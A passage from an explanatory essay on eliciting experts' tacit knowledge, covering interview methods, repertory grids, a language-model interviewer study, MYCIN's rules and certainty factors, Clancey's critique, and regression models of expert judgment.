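2. The interviewer repeats the story back, and together they draw up a timeline and mark each point where the expert could have acted differently.
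3. At each of these points, the interviewer asks what the expert saw, heard, expected and wanted to achieve.
4. The interviewer then varies the story, asking what a novice would have done or what single change would have led the expert to decide differently.

The third pass reveals cues that an expert would not think to list, because it has the expert recall the moment of using them. In one project in the NDMA collection, researchers interviewed 14 doctors, from interns to senior physicians, about recognising sepsis (a dangerous reaction to infection) in children. They collected 23 incidents and combined the cues from them into training scenarios. Experienced physicians recognised sepsis in these scenarios more often than junior doctors did, which suggests that doctors learn the cues through experience.

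The main weakness of asking about past cases is that it relies on memory. Ericsson and Simon put the least trust in accounts like these, given months later, although asking about a particular case is still better than asking how the expert usually decides. Memorable incidents are also untypical. The furnace operator would probably talk about the night a batch ruined the mould and not mention the hundreds of ordinary batches in the files, but a program would have to learn most of the job from those ordinary batches.

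The repertory grid is a contrived task that George Kelly, an American psychologist, introduced in 1955 to study how people see those around them. The interviewer presents three cases at a time and asks the expert how two of them are alike and different from the third. The answer supplies the two ends of a scale, which Kelly called a construct. The expert then rates every case on every scale.

In an invented example, a maintenance engineer decides which pumps to strip down for repair. The interviewer shows the engineer pumps A, B and C, and the engineer says that A and B hum evenly while C wavers. This gives a scale from an even hum (1) to a wavering one (5). Other sets of three pumps give two more scales, and the interviewer adds the engineer's verdict on whether to strip the pump down as a fourth.

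| Scale (1 to 5) | A | B | C | D | E | Total difference from verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even hum to wavering hum | 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Serviced recently to long ago | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Cool casing to hot casing | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| Leave running to strip down | 1 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

To compare two rows, the interviewer adds up the differences in their ratings, pump by pump. The ratings for hum differ from the verdict by 1 point, on pump B only. The largest possible difference is 4 points per pump, or 20 across all five, so the match between hum and verdict is 1 − 1/20, or 95%. The same calculation gives 75% for servicing and 60% for the heat of the casing. If the engineer had said in an interview that a hot casing is the main warning sign, the grid would give the interviewer a reason to ask again.

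Mismatches can be even more useful. Suppose a sixth pump, F, gets the same ratings as B on the first three scales (2, 3 and 4), but the engineer would strip it down at once. The grid is then missing a scale, so the interviewer can ask what separates F from B. That question is much easier to answer than "how do you decide?", and the answer might be a smell the engineer had never thought to mention.

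The grid does not record the order in which the engineer checks things, or rules such as "heat matters only if the hum wavers". The engineer must also have words for both ends of each scale. The verdict may also influence the ratings. In another of Nisbett and Wilson's studies, students watched an interview with a teacher who had a foreign accent and behaved either warmly or coldly. Most of those who saw the cold version found his accent irritating. They insisted that the accent had made them like him less, but the experiment showed that disliking him had made the accent irritating. An engineer who has already decided that a pump is failing may likewise hear its hum as wavering.

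The fourth method is to change the expert's task. Robert Hoffman, a psychologist who worked with interpreters of aerial photographs, recommended it in a 1987 article, *The Problem of Extracting the Knowledge of Experts from the Perspective of Experimental Psychology*. The interviewer first watches the expert do the job normally and notes what information the expert uses. Then the interviewer withholds some of that information, shortens the time available, or presents a rare and difficult case. Each change disrupts the expert's routine, so the expert has to pay attention to reasoning that had become automatic and can then report it.

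Unusual cases can also separate features that normally occur together. For the furnace operator, one such case would be an orange-burning batch from supplier A. A simpler test would be to hide the supplier code on ordinary batches. If the operator's verdicts stay the same, the operator does not need the code. However, experts who lack some of their usual information may fall back on methods they never use on the job, and some dislike giving verdicts under such conditions.

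Hoffman also compared methods by counting the new and informative statements each produced per minute of effort. Constrained tasks and difficult cases produced more per minute than open interviews. In trials later in the 1980s, Mike Burton, Nigel Shadbolt and colleagues found that thinking aloud was the least efficient method, because it took longer than interviewing and produced less. Contrived tasks, such as sorting cards into piles, did about as well as interviews.

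These counts favour methods that make experts talk. A statement that the expert learned as a student and never uses counts as much as one the expert uses to decide cases every day. Thinking aloud may produce fewer statements but more that the expert acts on. Yield also depends on the expert. In *The nature of expertise and its elicitation for business expert systems*, D'Agapeyeff, writing from a company with experience of such work, suggests that elicitation can be fairly simple, difficult or virtually impossible, depending on the expert and the expertise. He disputes the common view that it is always onerous. The work on PUFF, for example, was quick and easy.

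### When the answers mislead

Somebody may notice the gap when an expert leaves something out, but an interviewer who gets a fluent wrong answer has less reason to keep asking. Some fluent answers come from the textbook. In a 1983 article, Paul Johnson, who studied medical reasoning, described attending a professor's lectures on diagnosis and then watching him work differently on the wards. When Johnson pointed this out, the professor said that he did not know how he made diagnoses, but needed something to teach, so he made up plausible procedures and hoped that students would turn them into effective ones. An engineer who had only interviewed him would have built a program that followed the procedures from his lectures instead of what he did on the wards.

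Experts can also invent reasons afterwards without knowing it, as the stocking shoppers did. Being asked for reasons can also change the judgment. Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler (1991) had students taste and rate strawberry jams. Students who first analysed why they liked or disliked each jam agreed less with professional tasters than students who simply tasted. An interviewer who keeps asking "why?" may record verdicts that the expert would not have given at work. It is safer to collect the verdict first and ask for reasons afterwards.

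Interviewers need to take similar care with numbers. Patel and Shortliffe report that doctors, including specialists, are poor at estimating probabilities, and that people generally overestimate how often rare events happen and give too much weight to what they saw recently. A program that stores an expert's estimates stores these errors too. Patel and Shortliffe cite a review of medical decision-making which concluded that experts' biases are too small to matter in practice in elicitation, but they say that most people in the field disagree.

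When experts disagree, interviewers usually question several and combine their answers. Patel and Shortliffe think the benefits of this generally outweigh the drawbacks, because one person's knowledge may be incomplete or biased. They also note that a forceful participant can dominate a group, so that the supposed consensus is one person's opinion. Even a fair consensus may be the wrong target for a project meant to preserve a particular person's judgment. If surgeon A always pauses at a point where B and C carry on, a merged procedure will either lose the pause or impose it on everyone. Recording each expert separately lets whoever later has to decide between them see where they disagreed.

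Interviewers' own ideas about knowledge also shape what they record. The anthropologist Diana Forsythe spent years observing knowledge engineers in AI laboratories from the late 1980s onwards. In *Engineering Knowledge* (1993), she reported that they talked of knowledge as a substance to "extract" from an expert's head. They relied mostly on interviews, rarely observed experts at work, and tended to assume that people did what they said they did. They also thought of knowledge as something individuals have, so their systems left out much of what people know through working with others. In a hypothetical case, a doctor might say "I would order a scan" without mentioning that she first phones a colleague to find out whether the scanner has been reliable that week. An engineer who thinks of expertise as rules in one person's head would record the scan but not ask whether the doctor consults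 anyone before ordering it.

Forsythe's evidence comes from close observation of a few groups, and she did not test whether engineers with different assumptions would have built better systems. Her description still fits the colonoscopy study, where one analyst chose the questions and compiled the lists from the answers. It is also relevant to the chick study, where the researchers proposed the difference in shape and Carlson only agreed to it. An expert's agreement is weak evidence for an interviewer's theory, because people tend to accept plausible explanations of their own choices. The novices' results supported the theory much more strongly than Carlson's agreement did.

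### Language models as interviewers

Sullivan and colleagues cite an estimate that capturing one hour of expertise takes a trained analyst 30 to 35 hours. A language model can question a whole workforce at little cost. Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts*, built such an interviewer to find out what the columns of a company's data table mean. The model starts with the names of the table and its columns. It questions an employee, rewrites its description of the table, scores the description out of 10, lists what is still missing, and decides whether to continue or move on to someone the employee has recommended.

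The companies were simulated, and language models played the employees. In each of 864 runs, one employee of a company of 20, 75 or 200 people knew the whole table at the start. Pieces of it then spread through the staff according to a model of how diseases spread. The interviewer achieved what the paper calls "full-knowledge recall" in 820 runs, or 94.9%.

That phrase overstates what the researchers measured. A run counted as a success if the final report mentioned every column, and the interviewer had all the column names before its first question. Other measures compared its descriptions with the originals. Overlap in wording averaged 0.17 out of a maximum of 1, though a good paraphrase can also score low. A language model acting as judge gave an average of 4.37 out of 5 for faithfulness but only 2.65 for coherence. The interviewer also somewhat overrated its own reports, since its average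 mark for them fell from 7.43 to 6.75 when it could see the original description.

The simulation is more informative about finding people who know something. In companies of 200, the interviewer reached the employee with complete knowledge in only 14% of runs, but across all runs, how faithful its descriptions were had almost no correlation with whether it reached that employee. This could matter to an organisation whose expert has already left, because it suggests that an interviewer can assemble a description from fragments that colleagues picked up. But every fragment was a written statement in a simulated employee's prompt. The interviewer never faced a surgeon who knows by feel how hard to push, or a professor whose lectures differ from his practice. A model trained on textbooks may be especially prone to lead an expert towards the textbook answer. Comparing its interviews of real experts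 with an independently compiled list, as the cricothyrotomy researchers did with human interviewers, would show how much it recovers. Kunumi, which funded the work, has begun to use the system with its own employees. Zuin and colleagues say early results point to better documentation, but they give no figures.

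## Writing an expert's knowledge as rules

In the 1970s and 1980s, knowledge engineers usually encoded what they learned from an expert as if-then rules. MYCIN, the Stanford program that advised doctors on infections, is an especially useful example because its builders wrote at length about the method's strengths and weaknesses.

MYCIN dealt with a decision that doctors often have to make too early. A laboratory usually needs 24 to 48 hours or more to identify the bacteria in a sample, as *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* explains, and a very sick patient can't wait that long. The doctor therefore picks drugs that cover the likeliest bacteria. To capture how specialists do this, the team worked with two Stanford physicians, Stanley Cohen and Stanton Axline. Asking them to tell everything they knew was "totally useless", according to *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form*, but discussing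 difficult patients produced small pieces of knowledge that the team could write down as separate rules. One of MYCIN's rules, slightly simplified, applies if:

1. the infection that needs treatment is meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain;
2. there is only circumstantial evidence of the cause, such as the patient's history;
3. the meningitis is bacterial;
4. the patient is over 17; and
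5. the patient is an alcoholic.

The rule then concludes that there is evidence for two possible causes, pneumococcus (0.3) and *E. coli* (0.2).

### From a goal back to a question

MYCIN uses backward chaining, which means it starts from a goal and works back through the rules to facts that a doctor can supply. Its main goal is to choose a treatment, which requires a list of bacteria to treat. It takes each rule that could add a bacterium to the list and checks the rule's conditions in order. If a condition's truth is still unknown, determining it becomes a new goal, and MYCIN looks for rules that could do so. If none can, it asks the doctor.

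*The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1981) reproduces part of a MYCIN consultation about a patient called J. Smith. MYCIN is testing a rule that shares its first three conditions with the alcoholic rule. The fourth condition is that the patient is receiving corticosteroids, drugs that weaken the immune response. If all four hold, the rule points to *E. coli* (0.4), *Klebsiella* (0.2) or *Pseudomonas* (0.1). Under a second rule, a patient who is not immunosuppressed has definitely not received steroids. Under a third, a patient who is not a "compromised host", meaning someone with weakened defences against infection, is definitely not immunosuppressed. MYCIN therefore asks whether J. Smith is a compromised host. The doctor answers no, so the steroids rule fails without MYCIN asking about steroids.

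Before answering, the doctor can type WHY. MYCIN then prints the rule it is trying to apply, and each further WHY prints the rule one step closer to the main goal. These explanations are accurate in a way the stocking shoppers' were not, because the program prints the rules it is actually using.

### Adding up uncertain evidence

The numbers attached to a rule's conclusions are certainty factors. For evidence in favour of a conclusion they run from 0 to 1, and they measure how much more strongly the expert believes the conclusion on learning that the conditions hold. In *Major Lessons from This Work*, MYCIN's builders relate the factor to probability by the formula

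(P(h|e) − P(h)) / (1 − P(h)),

where P(h) is the probability of the conclusion beforehand and P(h|e) is its probability given the evidence. The formula gives the share of the remaining doubt that the evidence removes. If the probability rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the doubt falls from 0.8 to 0.4, so the factor is 0.5.

When two rules support the same conclusion with factors a and b, MYCIN combines them as a + b(1 − a). The first rule leaves doubt of 1 − a, and the second removes a share b of that doubt. Suppose an alcoholic adult with bacterial meningitis is also taking steroids, and every condition in both rules is certain. The alcoholism rule gives *E. coli* 0.2 and the steroids rule gives it 0.4, so the combined factor is 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.52. Applying the rules in the other order gives 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6, which is also 0.52.

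MYCIN ignores any conclusion with a certainty of 0.2 or less, to avoid pursuing weakly supported possibilities. Two rules that each give a bacterium 0.1 combine to give only 0.19, so it is ignored. Many modest clues, however, can make every conclusion look almost certain. Nine rules at 0.4 combine to give 0.99, and nine at 0.5 give 0.998, so two bacteria with rather different support become hard to tell apart. The formula also counts the same evidence twice if two rules depend on it, and the people writing the rules had to watch for this themselves.

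The worst difficulty for anyone who inherits such a system is that the factors mix likelihood with danger. A specialist might give a bacterium a higher number because it was likely, or because failing to treat it would be dangerous. The builders would have liked to keep the two apart, but the specialists were unwilling or unable to supply that much detail. Some rule authors also chose factors with the 0.2 threshold in mind. A successor who finds 0.3 in a rule cannot tell how much of it is caution. If a new treatment made the infection less dangerous, the number should fall, but nobody could work out by how much without asking the person who chose it. However, when the team varied the factors, the program's performance did not depend on precise values, and four or five degrees of strength would have been enough.

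### Power from knowledge, and the bottleneck

Feigenbaum drew the general lesson that his group's programs got their power mainly from specialised knowledge and only secondarily from their methods of reasoning. The group's earlier program DENDRAL, begun in the mid-1960s, worked out the structure of organic molecules from laboratory measurements. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* describes it as the first AI program to emphasise specialised knowledge over general problem-solving methods.

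MYCIN is good evidence for Feigenbaum's claim. Backward chaining was a simple, well-known technique, and the builders were somewhat surprised that it was enough for expert-level performance. The same engine, given different rules, interpreted lung tests in PUFF. But both programs chose conclusions from a fixed list, which for MYCIN contained 120 organisms. Choosing the best combination of drugs was a different kind of problem. The team never managed to express all of it as rules, so they wrote part of it as an ordinary step-by-step procedure.

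If a program's power comes from its knowledge, progress depends on how fast people can supply that knowledge. This limit became known as the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. To get around it, the MYCIN team built tools that let experts enter and correct rules themselves, but thought these would probably suffice only in very simple fields, because experts in more complex fields seemed to have less time. The team also considered having a program read medical articles, but concluded that simplifying the articles for it would take as much intellectual effort as writing the rules. They lacked the resources to try learning rules from cases, which would also have been hard because it takes expertise to tell which rule in a chain led to a wrong answer.

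Adding experts could also complicate the work, because the team had no tool for reconciling the different concepts they used. Its best solution was to put one person, a "czar", in charge of keeping the rules consistent. The program's final rules therefore depended on the czar's judgment as well as the experts'.

### What MYCIN could not teach

William Clancey joined the project in 1975 and later built GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. GUIDON could not justify the rules or fully explain how to approach a case, even though the rules had come from specialists and MYCIN had performed well in formal evaluations, including a blinded one. Clancey went back through the rules to find out what was missing.

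The medical expert system MYCIN has a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to patients under 8 years old. The drug builds up in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. A doctor who knows this can also see when to break the rule, because black teeth are better than death from an infection that no other drug will stop. MYCIN can't make that comparison because it contains only the rule and not the reason for it.

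The alcoholic rule leaves out more, because its five conditions do different jobs.

| Condition | Its job | Knowledge that the rule omits |
|---|---|---|
| Meningitis; bacterial | Make the program establish the general type of disease before looking for a particular bacterium | That diseases form a hierarchy, which a doctor can search from the top down |
| Only circumstantial evidence | Limits the rule to cases without direct laboratory evidence | That a patient's history should count for less once there is direct evidence |
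| Over 17 | Stops the program from asking whether a child is an alcoholic | That children are rarely alcoholics |
| Alcoholic | Supplies the medical evidence | Why alcoholism makes this infection more likely |

The missing medical reason is that alcoholics tend to inhale secretions from the mouth and throat, where pneumococcus normally lives. The bacteria reach the lungs and travel in the blood to the membranes around the brain, and the patient's weakened defences let them grow.

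The strategy is implicit in the order of the conditions. The order doesn't affect which patients satisfy a rule, but it matters because MYCIN checks the conditions in turn. About 40 rules begin with the same three conditions as the alcoholic rule. If an editor moved those conditions to the end of all 40, MYCIN would ask about drinking, burns and operations before it had established whether the meningitis was bacterial. Similarly, the age condition comes before the alcohol condition so that MYCIN doesn't ask whether a child drinks. The builders also added a check that rejects a rule immediately if any of its conditions is already known to be false. This prevents the question about drinking when the child's age is on file, but it doesn't record why the age condition is in the rule.

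*The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form* describes it as an advantage that experts did not have to worry about the order of the rules. This is compatible with Clancey's finding, which concerns the order of conditions within a rule. Because MYCIN generally tries every relevant rule, the order of the rules has little effect on its conclusions, but it does affect the order of its questions. Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, notes that MYCIN tries rules in the order in which people entered them. In one consultation, question 34 (about alcohol) and question 38 (about removal of the spleen) both bear on pneumococcus, but the three questions between them are about other things. A student learning from MYCIN how to question a patient would learn a sequence that no doctor had chosen.

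Clancey also found that MYCIN lacked the general ideas that tie rules together. One rule links a very low white blood cell count to *E. coli*, *Pseudomonas* and *Klebsiella*, and the steroids rule names the same three bacteria. Both rules hold because bacteria that normally live harmlessly in the body can cause an infection when something has weakened the patient's defences. A doctor who knows this can apply it to any other condition that weakens the defences, but MYCIN needs a new rule for each one.

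Another rule is a table that divides the amount of protein in the spinal fluid into five ranges and gives three or four certainty factors for each. When Clancey asked about it, an expert summed it up in one sentence, saying to think of a virus below 40 and of bacteria, fungi or tuberculosis above 100. The expert added the more general principle that low values suggest a short-term illness and high values a severe or long-lasting one. Someone who knows this can spot a misplaced number in the table, which would be hard to revise from its contents alone.

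Clancey sorts the missing knowledge into three kinds. Support knowledge is the reason a rule is correct, such as the effect of tetracycline on teeth. Structural knowledge consists of general categories, such as "compromised host" or "common cause", that connect particular facts. Strategic knowledge is the plan for deciding what to consider next.

### Right answers without the expert's reasoning

MYCIN matched its experts' reasoning only in part. Unlike the furnace program, which relied on the supplier code, it used features that doctors really do consider, such as alcoholism, steroids and white cell counts. Clancey accepts that its basic links between evidence and diagnosis match associations in experts' minds. But agreement in reasons also requires using the features in the same way, and MYCIN did not. Doctors concentrate on a few candidate diagnoses and choose questions that will separate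 them, while MYCIN worked through everything relevant in an arbitrary order.

The effect of the missing justifications is harder to assess. When Clancey asked physicians to justify rules that they believed and followed, they very often could not, or they answered so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reporting steps they normally go through. On an ordinary case, a specialist may therefore go straight from evidence to conclusion, just as MYCIN does. The two differ on unusual cases. A form of meningitis caused by the fungus *Coccidioides* once appeared in the San Francisco Bay Area in patients who had not visited the San Joaquin Valley, where people normally catch it. Freak winds had carried the organism to them. Doctors could make sense of this because they knew that people catch the disease through contact with the organism, and that travel is only the usual way of coming into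 contact with it. In the terms used earlier, MYCIN had answer agreement, but the gaps in its rules limited its agreement under change.

An organisation about to lose an expert should worry most about how the missing knowledge was recovered. Clancey needed many hours with the people who wrote the rules to untangle them, even though he had worked on the project himself. Without their help, he could still have noticed that 40 rules began the same way and guessed at the strategy behind them. He could have looked up the effects of tetracycline in a textbook. But if a rule of thumb was in no textbook, like many of those in PUFF, he might have had nowhere to look.

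### NEOMYCIN separates strategy from medicine

Clancey then rebuilt MYCIN's knowledge as a new system. In *NEOMYCIN*, Clancey and Letsinger (1981) describe how they separated the different kinds of knowledge. A hierarchy of diseases runs from general categories to particular organisms. Causal rules link findings to the conditions that produce them. Trigger rules bring a disease into consideration when a striking sign appears, such as meningitis when a patient has a stiff neck and a headache. Screening rules hold everyday relations, such as the one between age and alcoholism, that MYCIN's rules had left implicit in the order of their conditions.

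The strategy is in separate "meta-rules" that mention no particular disease. Under one of them, if two candidate diagnoses differ in some feature of the disease process, the program should ask a question that distinguishes them. The same meta-rule could apply to another branch of medicine, and a teaching program can show it to a student as advice.

A sample case shows the meta-rules at work. Mike, aged four, has double vision. This triggers the hypothesis of meningitis with a certainty of 0.7, and NEOMYCIN asks how long he has had neurological signs. The answer is 13 days, which suggests a chronic form. The doctor then mentions a headache, so the program asks about a stiff neck, and the certainty of meningitis rises to 0.91. (The combination formula gives this figure if the second rule also carries 0.7.) The program then compares chronic meningitis with a brain abscess. Both are long-lasting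 infections of the central nervous system, but an abscess is confined to one place, so the program asks whether Mike has signs that point to one part of the brain. Later, it asks whether he is a compromised host before asking specifically about leukaemia, as an expert would, although the first example in the prompt, "alcoholic", is unsuitable for a four-year-old.

In preliminary runs, NEOMYCIN gave results comparable to MYCIN's and asked fewer questions. This is encouraging, but the version used for Mike's case generally had only one or two rules for each diagnosis. The case shows that the design can produce a sensible line of questioning, but not that doctors would have asked the same questions. The original paper says that NEOMYCIN "constitutes a psychological model" of diagnosis, because Clancey and Letsinger based its strategy on records of experts solving cases. The introduction to a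 later reprint says only that the system "attempts to capture psychological characteristics" of diagnostic reasoning.

Clancey and Letsinger write that they did not yet understand how experts organise their candidate diagnoses, how they resume their reasoning after an interruption, or how urgency, cost and human values affect their decisions. Some of the strategy also remained implicit in the order of the meta-rules, which still determined whether the program looked at neighbouring diseases before more specific ones.

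NEOMYCIN still did not use the medical justifications in its reasoning, but stored them as text to show to students. In Mike's case, the program asks whether he has ever been to an area where *Coccidioides* is common. When the doctor answers no, the rules for that infection fail. NEOMYCIN could have explained to a student why travel matters, but it would still have missed the possibility that wind had carried the fungus to Mike.

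### Clancey's second thoughts

Twelve years later Clancey concluded that he had misdescribed the rules. As a student he had labelled his printout of them "What Mycin Knows". *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (Clancey, 1993) proposes "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know" as a more accurate label. The word "our" matters as much as "representations", because the rules were partly the engineers' own work. The engineers had thought they were passing on the experts' knowledge without adding anything, but they had helped to invent new concepts and causal models. A specialist who approved a rule may only have found the engineers' model acceptable, as Carlson did with the account of the chick sexers' bump.

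Clancey also changed his mind about justifications. He had treated them as objective documentation of why a rule was correct, but he came to think that a useful justification should describe what was wrong with the rule's previous version and how people had been using it. MYCIN's team had made a start by storing each rule's author, a date, references and sometimes a written justification. The program didn't use these notes in its reasoning, but a successor could read them.

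He still defended the division into strategy, structure and support, but he no longer believed that making everything explicit always improves a program. NEOMYCIN has a meta-rule for choosing general questions over specific ones. An engineer could replace it with the exact conditions under which a doctor does this, such as when the doctor is in a hurry and the specific finding is rare. Much as in Ryle's regress, the program would then need more information to apply the rule, including how rare each finding is and whether the doctor is in a hurry that day. It might also fail to apply the rule in cases where the vaguer version would have helped.

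Clancey thought students most needed to learn what lay outside the model, such as when the classification of diseases is misleading, who drew it up, and how doctors settle disagreements about it. If he could have started again, he would have given students MYCIN itself and challenged them to find cases in the clinic where it failed and explain why.

### Why expert systems disappointed, and where they worked

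By the end of the 1980s many organisations had lost enthusiasm for expert systems. One common explanation is brittleness, the tendency of a program to fail abruptly on cases its builders did not foresee. The computer scientist John McCarthy entered a sample of amniotic fluid, which surrounds a baby in the womb, as coming from a male patient, and MYCIN accepted it. MYCIN also depended on its users to recognise when it was relevant. It could help to confirm meningitis, but only after a doctor had suspected the disease and ordered the right tests.

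Others point to the effort MYCIN required. Its rules took work to build, and its users had to type answers to 50 or 60 questions, some about data already stored on other computers in the same building. Most doctors would rather phone a specialist. The team had intended to test the program on hospital wards but never did, and stopped developing its medical knowledge in 1978. This history is poor evidence against recording expertise as rules, because a program with perfect rules would have been just as tiresome to use.

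A third explanation, that outsiders could not modify the rules, is more damaging to the hope of preserving an expert's judgment. The people who wrote the rules had fitted them together in ways they did not write down, although the rules looked like separate pieces that anyone could add or remove. The meanings of terms also drifted. In MYCIN, an organism's "significance" came to cover both evidence of infection and evidence that the sample was uncontaminated. The program still gave correct advice, so nothing prompted its developers to separate the two meanings, but a newcomer would have found the rules harder to understand and change. Clancey at first thought a more principled design would prevent such drift, but by 1993 he regarded it as an inherent part of how people revise their concepts.

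Defenders of expert systems reply that many of them worked well on narrow tasks. PUFF did, and so did XCON, which the Digital Equipment Corporation used to configure customers' computer orders. Daniel Bobrow, Sanjay Mittal and Mark Stefik took this view in *Expert Systems: Perils and Promise* (1986), which reviewed projects and proposed guidelines for choosing suitable applications and managing their development. Such guidelines make sense only if at least some of the failures came from applying rules to the wrong problems or managing projects badly, rather than from a flaw in every rule-based system.

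*Major Lessons from This Work*, by MYCIN's builders, recommends their method for tasks where the answer comes from a list fixed in advance, the evidence is a single snapshot, and a limited vocabulary can describe every case. It also says that experts should need some time to reason about the problem, though not dozens of hours. That condition excludes chick sexers, who decide almost instantly, and probably the furnace operator, who judges a flame at a glance. Rules suit experts who work through a problem in steps they can discuss, so a plant that wanted to preserve the operator's judgment might do better to start from the 500 recorded decisions.

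## Predicting an expert's decisions without the reasoning

A file of past decisions is enough to build a model of the judge, and nobody has to interview the expert. The idea goes back at least to 1923, when Henry Wallace, later vice president of the United States, suggested analysing the verdicts of corn judges in this way, as Dawes (1979) notes in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*. The builder needs a set of cases, each listing the information the expert had (the "cues") and the expert's decision, all as numbers. The usual formula is a weighted sum,

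J = b₀ + b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ + … + bₖXₖ,

where J is the predicted decision, X₁ to Xₖ are the cues, and the b's are constants. Linear regression chooses the constants that make the squared gaps between predicted and actual decisions as small as possible in total. The correlation R between predictions and decisions measures the fit, from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfect), and R² is the share of the variation in the decisions that the formula accounts for.

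### Psychologist D

Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, compared such a formula with an expert's own account. (This is Paul Hoffman, not the Robert Hoffman who worked with interpreters of aerial photographs.) Psychologist D rated people's sociability from eight scores on a personality questionnaire and described the method at length. For a high rating, D generally wanted at least two of three scores (exhibitionism, dominance and heterosexuality) to be well above average, and abasement to be average or low. D considered the other four scores in pairs. Change and affiliation, for instance, mattered only if both were quite high or both quite low. If both were extremely low and everything else pointed to a high rating, D would "suspect the reliability of the test".

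Hoffman turned this account into a formula. He multiplied the scores in each pair together, made every cue count for more the further it was from the average, and used regression to set the weights. The formula's results correlated 0.88 with D's ratings, accounting for 77% of the variation. A plain weighted sum of the scores did slightly better, with a correlation of 0.91, accounting for 83%. D had also estimated how much each part of the method mattered, and had overestimated the importance of both pairs. Hoffman suggests that people may like to think of themselves as more complex than they are.

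Hoffman admits that one psychologist is not enough to support that conclusion, and his formula was only one translation of D's words. A product can be large when only one of the two scores is extreme, which is not what D described, and the formula did not allow for doubts about the test. Other research is more favorable to experts. Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, describe experiments in which people were quite good at picking out their own set of weights from among other people's, although people often cannot state their weights accurately. An engineer could therefore show an expert several fitted formulas and ask which one looks familiar.

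### Why a good prediction does not reveal the process

Even a formula that predicted D's decisions perfectly would not show how D thinks. Hoffman proved this with a short example. Suppose that X + Y predicts a judge's decisions from two cues, X and Y. Then √(X² + 2XY + Y²) predicts them equally well, because the two formulas give the same number whenever X + Y is not negative. No one could tell from any record of decisions whether the judge adds the cues or squares, multiplies and takes a root.

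Hoffman called such formulas "paramorphic", a term he borrowed from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite have the same chemical formula, calcium carbonate, but different crystal structures. A model of the judge likewise describes the judge's decisions accurately but doesn't show how the judge reached them.

Hoffman's two formulas agree on every possible case, so the choice between them matters little for preserving an expert's judgment. It matters more when two rules agree on every recorded case but differ on others. Ludwig Wittgenstein raised this problem in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) with a pupil who learns to count in twos, does so correctly up to 1000, and then continues 1004, 1008, 1012. The pupil thinks this is carrying on in the same way, and the teacher's examples do not rule it out.

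Saul Kripke developed the argument in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* sets out his version. In it, someone who has only ever added numbers below 57 is asked for 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic objects that by "plus" the person always meant "quus", an operation that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. The right answer would then be 5. All of the person's earlier sums fit both operations.

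Kripke's sceptic goes on to argue that nothing else about the person, including anything in their mind, settles which operation they meant. Kripke presents this argument without endorsing it, and one can reject it and still accept the narrower point about records. The furnace operator's 500 files fit both the colour rule and the supplier rule, just as the old sums fit both "plus" and "quus". The furnace case is worse in one respect, because the supplier rule is as simple as the colour rule, whereas addition is so much simpler than "quus" that hardly anyone would take "quus" seriously.

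A simple model can also predict judgments well without showing how they were made. In an experiment by Yntema and Torgerson (1961), which Dawes describes, people learned to estimate the value of ellipses. The experimenters had set the values by multiplying size (i), eccentricity (j) and greyness (k) in pairs and adding the products: ij + jk + ik. This rule never adds the cues themselves, yet an equally weighted sum of the cues correlated 0.97 with the true values, because both rise whenever any cue does. D's 0.91 is therefore weak evidence that D was adding.

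The psychologist Kenneth Hammond brought these methods into the study of clinical judgment. Dhami and Mumpower report that in 1964 he and his colleagues called clinicians' inferences nearly identical to multiple regression. He later admitted he had overemphasised regression. By then other researchers were fitting people's judgments with quite different rules, some of which decide a case on a single cue.

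### A model that is more accurate than its judge

A formula that misrepresents how an expert thinks may still outperform the expert. Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, used ratings that the psychologist Paul Meehl had collected from 29 clinical psychologists. Each had rated 861 psychiatric patients from seven hospitals and clinics on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic, using only the 11 scores from a personality questionnaire called the MMPI. Specialists in the test believed that the pattern of the scores mattered, so a weighted sum of them should have been a poor substitute for a clinician's judgment. Goldberg fitted a weighted sum to each clinician's ratings, then compared both the clinician's ratings and the formula's with the patients' actual diagnoses, psychotic or neurotic.

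| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Typical clinician | 0.28 |
| Typical model of a clinician | 0.31 |
| Average rating of all 29 clinicians | 0.35 |
| Most accurate clinician | 0.39 |
| Most accurate model of a clinician | 0.43 |
| Simple formula (three scores added, two subtracted) | 0.44 |
| Best weighted sum of all 11 scores | 0.46 |

The model was more accurate than the clinician it came from in 86% of cases. When Goldberg built the models from only a tenth of the profiles (about 86) and tested them on the rest, 72% were still more accurate than their clinicians, so the result did not depend on testing the models on the profiles used to build them.

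The simple formula came from earlier work on the diagnoses themselves and did not use any clinician's ratings. It was more accurate than each of the 29 clinicians, so an organisation that knows how its past cases turned out and cares only about accuracy has little reason to model an expert. Goldberg recommends modelling the expert only where nobody can check the outcomes.

The lens model equation explains how a copy can surpass the original. Hammond and his colleagues introduced it in 1964, building on the work of Egon Brunswik, who studied how people perceive the world through imperfect cues. In the version Goldberg used, it reads

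rₐ = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²).

- rₐ is the judge's accuracy, the correlation between the judgments and the truth.
- Rₑ is the correlation between the truth and the weighted sum of cues that best predicts it.
- Rₛ is the correlation between the judgments and the weighted sum that best predicts them, which is the model of the judge.
- G is the correlation between those two weighted sums. It is high if the judge weights the cues well.
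- C is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained. It is positive if the judge picks up something true that no weighted sum of these cues can express.

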